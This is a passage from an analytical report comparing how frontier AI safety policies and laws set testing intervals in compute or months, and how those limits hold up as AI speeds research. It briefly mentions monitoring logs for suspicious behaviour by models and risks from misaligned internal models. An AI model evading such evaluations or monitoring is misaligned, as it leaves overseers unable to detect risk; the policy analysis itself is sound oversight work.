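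Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, replaced the scheduled tests with Risk Reports, which assess all the company's public models and some internal ones together. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, argues that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections may set the pace. It adds that the company can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. These are reasons to avoid fixed commitments and detailed test plans, but they don't much help decide whether a multiple of effective compute is a better trigger than a number of months.

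OpenAI and Google DeepMind both began by tying tests to growth in effective compute. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to test at every doubling of effective compute during training. The April 2025 version applies to systems that substantially advance the capability frontier, which leaves more to judgement. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, it promised only to test its most powerful models regularly.

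| Policy | Trigger in effective compute | Trigger in time | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months | |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | A report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable or riskier model |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | None | |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | None | A substantial advance in capability |
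| DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning | |
| DeepMind, February 2025 | None | "Regularly" | |

### Six months at twice the speed

To see what these limits amount to when progress accelerates, suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year at the old pace, as in the earlier conversions. At twice that pace, it grows 225-fold a year.

| Limit | Growth between checks at the old pace | Growth between checks at twice the pace |
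|---|---|---|
| 2 times effective compute | 2 times, every 3.1 months | 2 times, every 1.5 months |
| 4 times effective compute | 4 times, every 6.1 months | 4 times, every 3.1 months |
| 6 times effective compute | 6 times, every 7.9 months | 6 times, every 4.0 months |
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| 12 months | 15 times | 225 times |

At the old pace of progress, Anthropic's six-month limit and its fourfold compute limit were almost the same rule, so extending the interval in 2024 made little difference. At double that pace, a developer that had to obey whichever limit came first would test every three months, and its evidence would never trail by more than a factor of four. With only the six-month limit, that factor can reach 15. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, so the company gave up the compute trigger just as it was becoming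 the stricter of the two limits.

The actual limit is looser than six months, because a Risk Report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used all 30 days for the August report. If the next report came out six months later, the evidence in the August report would be seven months old. Seven months allows growth by a factor of 4.9 at the old pace and 24 at twice that pace.

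Two other triggers are supposed to fill the gap. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also has to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any publicly analysed model. Because the comparison is with models already analysed rather than with the last release, a developer can't avoid the rule by making many small capability increases.

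A system card counts as a public analysis, so a developer could publish a thin card with each release and reset the comparison every time. The 30-day deadline for internal models starts when the developer determines that a model is riskier, not when training ends, so a developer that is slow to decide gets more time to publish.

Anthropic guarantees that its Risk Reports will cover the internal models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It includes other internal models only if it judges that they significantly raise the risk. METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, according to findings quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. A model that every researcher consults all day could therefore fall outside the guarantee.

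A developer can weaken a limit set in effective compute by choosing the performance measure that shows the smallest gain, or by leaving out the compute it spends after pretraining. Under either kind of limit, it can also test on schedule but badly. Anthropic found that some of its own tests from the first year lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A less careful company could omit the same techniques on purpose and still meet every testing deadline.

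### A threshold for the pace itself

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for how fast AI is advancing. The company first defined it in effective compute and later in terms of capability.

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning growth in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and it set the threshold at two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold.

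The test in Version 3.0 was instead whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier than doubling progress. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities.

In version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

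- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities.
- Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would predict if AI were contributing little to research. It also has to be twice the fastest pace the company has sustained, without much AI help, over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
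- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

This one definition uses years, model generations and capability, and Anthropic explains it with an example in effective compute. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that rate of progress, it would grow about 81-fold in a year.

The threshold depends heavily on the baseline. Doubling the pace squares the annual growth factor, so a 35-fold baseline gives a threshold of more than 1,000-fold a year, while a 9-fold baseline gives 81-fold. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace comes to about 170-fold a year if that pace was 15-fold. Anthropic would then be well short of the old definition's 1,000-fold a year, which is about 2.6 times the 15-fold pace, but close to the present definition's threshold of 2 times.

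The requirement to compare progress with a world without AI help could raise the threshold again. METR's guess about AI's share implies that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. Double that rate would be 2.4 times the old pace. METR's central estimate of 1.9 falls further short of 2.4 than of 2, although its interval runs up to 2.8.

A developer could exploit this definition through its choice of baseline. If it counts a burst of three quick releases as its fastest sustained pace, it crosses the threshold only by doubling the speed of that burst. If the burst was 1.4 times as fast as the average for the period, the developer could reach 2.7 times the average and still stay below the threshold. It could also attribute more of its speed to hiring and computing power, which outsiders would find hard to check without its records.

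### Has Anthropic crossed it?

METR's review of the August risk report left open whether the July models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR disagrees. Having read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold.

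Anthropic's own position changed within weeks, in its filings with the US securities regulator ahead of its public share sale. The original filing of 26 October warned investors that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November Anthropic added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a system card dated 9 November, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its new model Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold.

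The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner points out that a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a developer that waits for proof will act late. METR had raised a similar issue in its review of the February risk report. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research, and recommended that the company report more leading indicators.

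A threshold that a developer can meet with a forecast shortens the delay but is harder to check. Outside evaluators can examine past benchmark scores, but to check Anthropic's forecast they would need to know which models it has in mind and how much acceleration it expects from them, and the filing includes neither. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing. Anthropic's forecast led it to declare the threshold met, which makes it less likely that the company was bending the evidence in its own favour. But another developer could use an equally private forecast to say that the threshold was still far away.

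Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but does not commit to following them if other companies don't. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety. The condition about competitors would be hard to meet while several companies are close to the frontier.

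The policy also requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. But the threshold is a pace of progress, which describes a series of models. After the November filing, Anthropic could conclude that its research programme has met the threshold but no single model has, in which case the strict requirement for outside review would not yet apply. Its plans for the threshold do include outside review of its reports, so this would matter only if the company wanted to avoid that review.

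### A nine-month lag on research models

Some proposals would slow capability research itself. The AI Futures Project published several tentative options in August 2026, which Gan summarises and simulates. In one, developers could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Newer models could serve customers but not help build their successors, which would leave nine months to study each model before it influenced others.

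This rule becomes stricter as progress accelerates, unlike a retesting interval. At the old pace, the newest model would have 7.6 times the effective compute of the model doing the research. At twice that pace, it would have 58 times as much, so the researchers would give up a much better assistant.

Gan's simulation shows that the rule would still delay the takeoff by less than its name suggests. A full year of delay requires a 21-month lag. Solving the same equations with a nine-month lag gives a delay of about seven and a half months over the whole takeoff. The rule removes only the extra help that newer models would give, while the developer's computing power keeps doubling every six months. Early in the scenario, models nine months apart differ little, so having to use the older one barely slows researchers.

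Most of the slowdown therefore comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous. Gan calculates that if safety research accomplished nothing in the extra time, the 21-month lag would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Across ten assumptions about how safety research works, the lag's effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall.

A regulator enforcing the lag would have to know which model capability researchers are using. A developer could train an old model on a new one's outputs and keep the old name, much as Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in 2024. It could also let the newest model do safety research and pass useful methods to the capability team. Gan notes that regulators would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell training from serving customers.

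The AI Futures Project also suggests minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed in Gan's scenario. Because compute quadruples every year, after about 20 months 5% would be as much compute as the original 50%. A limit set as a share of compute therefore loosens as compute grows, unless the regulator keeps tightening it.

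### A cap of 1 percent a month

Another of the project's options is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at a level such as 1% a month. The cap would be the same however fast a company advanced. In the earlier example with invented hazards, a lab that gained 1 point of capability a month had a hazard of 0.02 a month, and one that gained 2 points had a hazard of 0.03. Under a cap of 0.02, the faster lab would have to slow to the other's pace or improve its protections.

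The cap limits monthly risk but not total risk, so a company could comply every month and still impose a large total risk by staying at a dangerous level for years. Three companies that each stayed at exactly 1% a month for 18 months would together create a 42% risk of catastrophe. Gan suggests a budget for cumulative hazard, which would limit the total directly.

The cap also delays development by an unpredictable amount, because a developer needs enough safety knowledge to stay under it. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge. A company that put all its compute into safety research would need at least 17 months to make up the difference. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, staying under the cap would delay development by 25 months, and at a quarter of the assumed productivity, by 52 months. A rule that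 fixed the lag instead would set the dates but let the risk vary.

A regulator may be unable to meet both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, so Gan allows 12 months of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no allocation of compute could meet both limits.

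The cap's main weakness is that it depends on an estimate. Assessors would have to tell 0.9% from 1.1%, but METR and Anthropic could not settle whether an acceleration was 1.97 or 2, even with the same private data. A developer could satisfy the cap by choosing generous assessors or showing them only favourable evidence. Because the cap applies to each company separately, a developer could also move its riskiest work into a new company with its own allowance.

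### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a limit in calendar time in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026. He argued that slowing the growth of capabilities could give researchers another year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

The value of an extra year depends on the developer's starting pace. A developer that spreads one year's worth of development over two years works at half speed. For Anthropic, by METR's estimate, half speed would be about 0.95 times its pace before October 2025. Amodei's extra year would therefore return the company to roughly its speed 12 months earlier, when its safety work was already behind.

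How developers use the time matters just as much. Gan estimates that during a pause in capability research, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual if the freed compute goes to safety research, but only half as fast as usual if all compute goes to serving customers. By these assumptions, a year spent on safety adds more safety knowledge than four years spent serving customers. A company could therefore keep a promise to delay every milestone by a year and still learn very little about safety.

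Companies could also slow their public releases while continuing to train and use stronger models internally. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company as part of its effort to pace the frontier, according to McCandlish's post, which ETV Bharat reprinted. Evaluators with that access could see the internal models as well as the released ones.

A leading country might also lose its lead if it took an extra two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would take a year to catch up if the leader halted completely. Catching up would take longer if the leader only slowed down, but a rival that sped up would shorten that time.

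### Six months in Europe, a year in Illinois

GovAI describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. The laws and codes mostly set their limits in months.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to update their safety report on each of their most capable models on the market at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month. They also run lighter tests during development, at points they choose and can define by time, compute or stage of training.

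Under the six-month limit, effective compute can grow 3.9 times between updates at the old pace and 15 times at twice that pace. The limit matters most for a model that stays on the market while its developer adds tools or trains it further, because a new model needs its own report anyway. The test points that developers choose themselves could be much stricter, since a developer that tested at every doubling of effective compute would test every six weeks at the faster pace. But a developer that wanted to avoid inconvenient results could choose points early in training, when dangerous abilities are least likely to appear.

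Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. A yearly interval is the loosest limit considered here, allowing effective compute to grow 15-fold at the old pace and 225-fold at twice that pace. The usual gain of 14 points a year on Epoch's scale would become 28, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If an audit covers only the models in use on a given date, a developer could schedule it just before a major release each year. Auditors would then examine only outgoing models, and each new one would run for nearly a year without an audit.

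The start date also adds delay. Even if the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, that is more than 13 months after Anthropic's filing of 10 November. At the company's current pace, as estimated by METR, it would make as much progress before the first audit as it would have made in over two years at its earlier rate.
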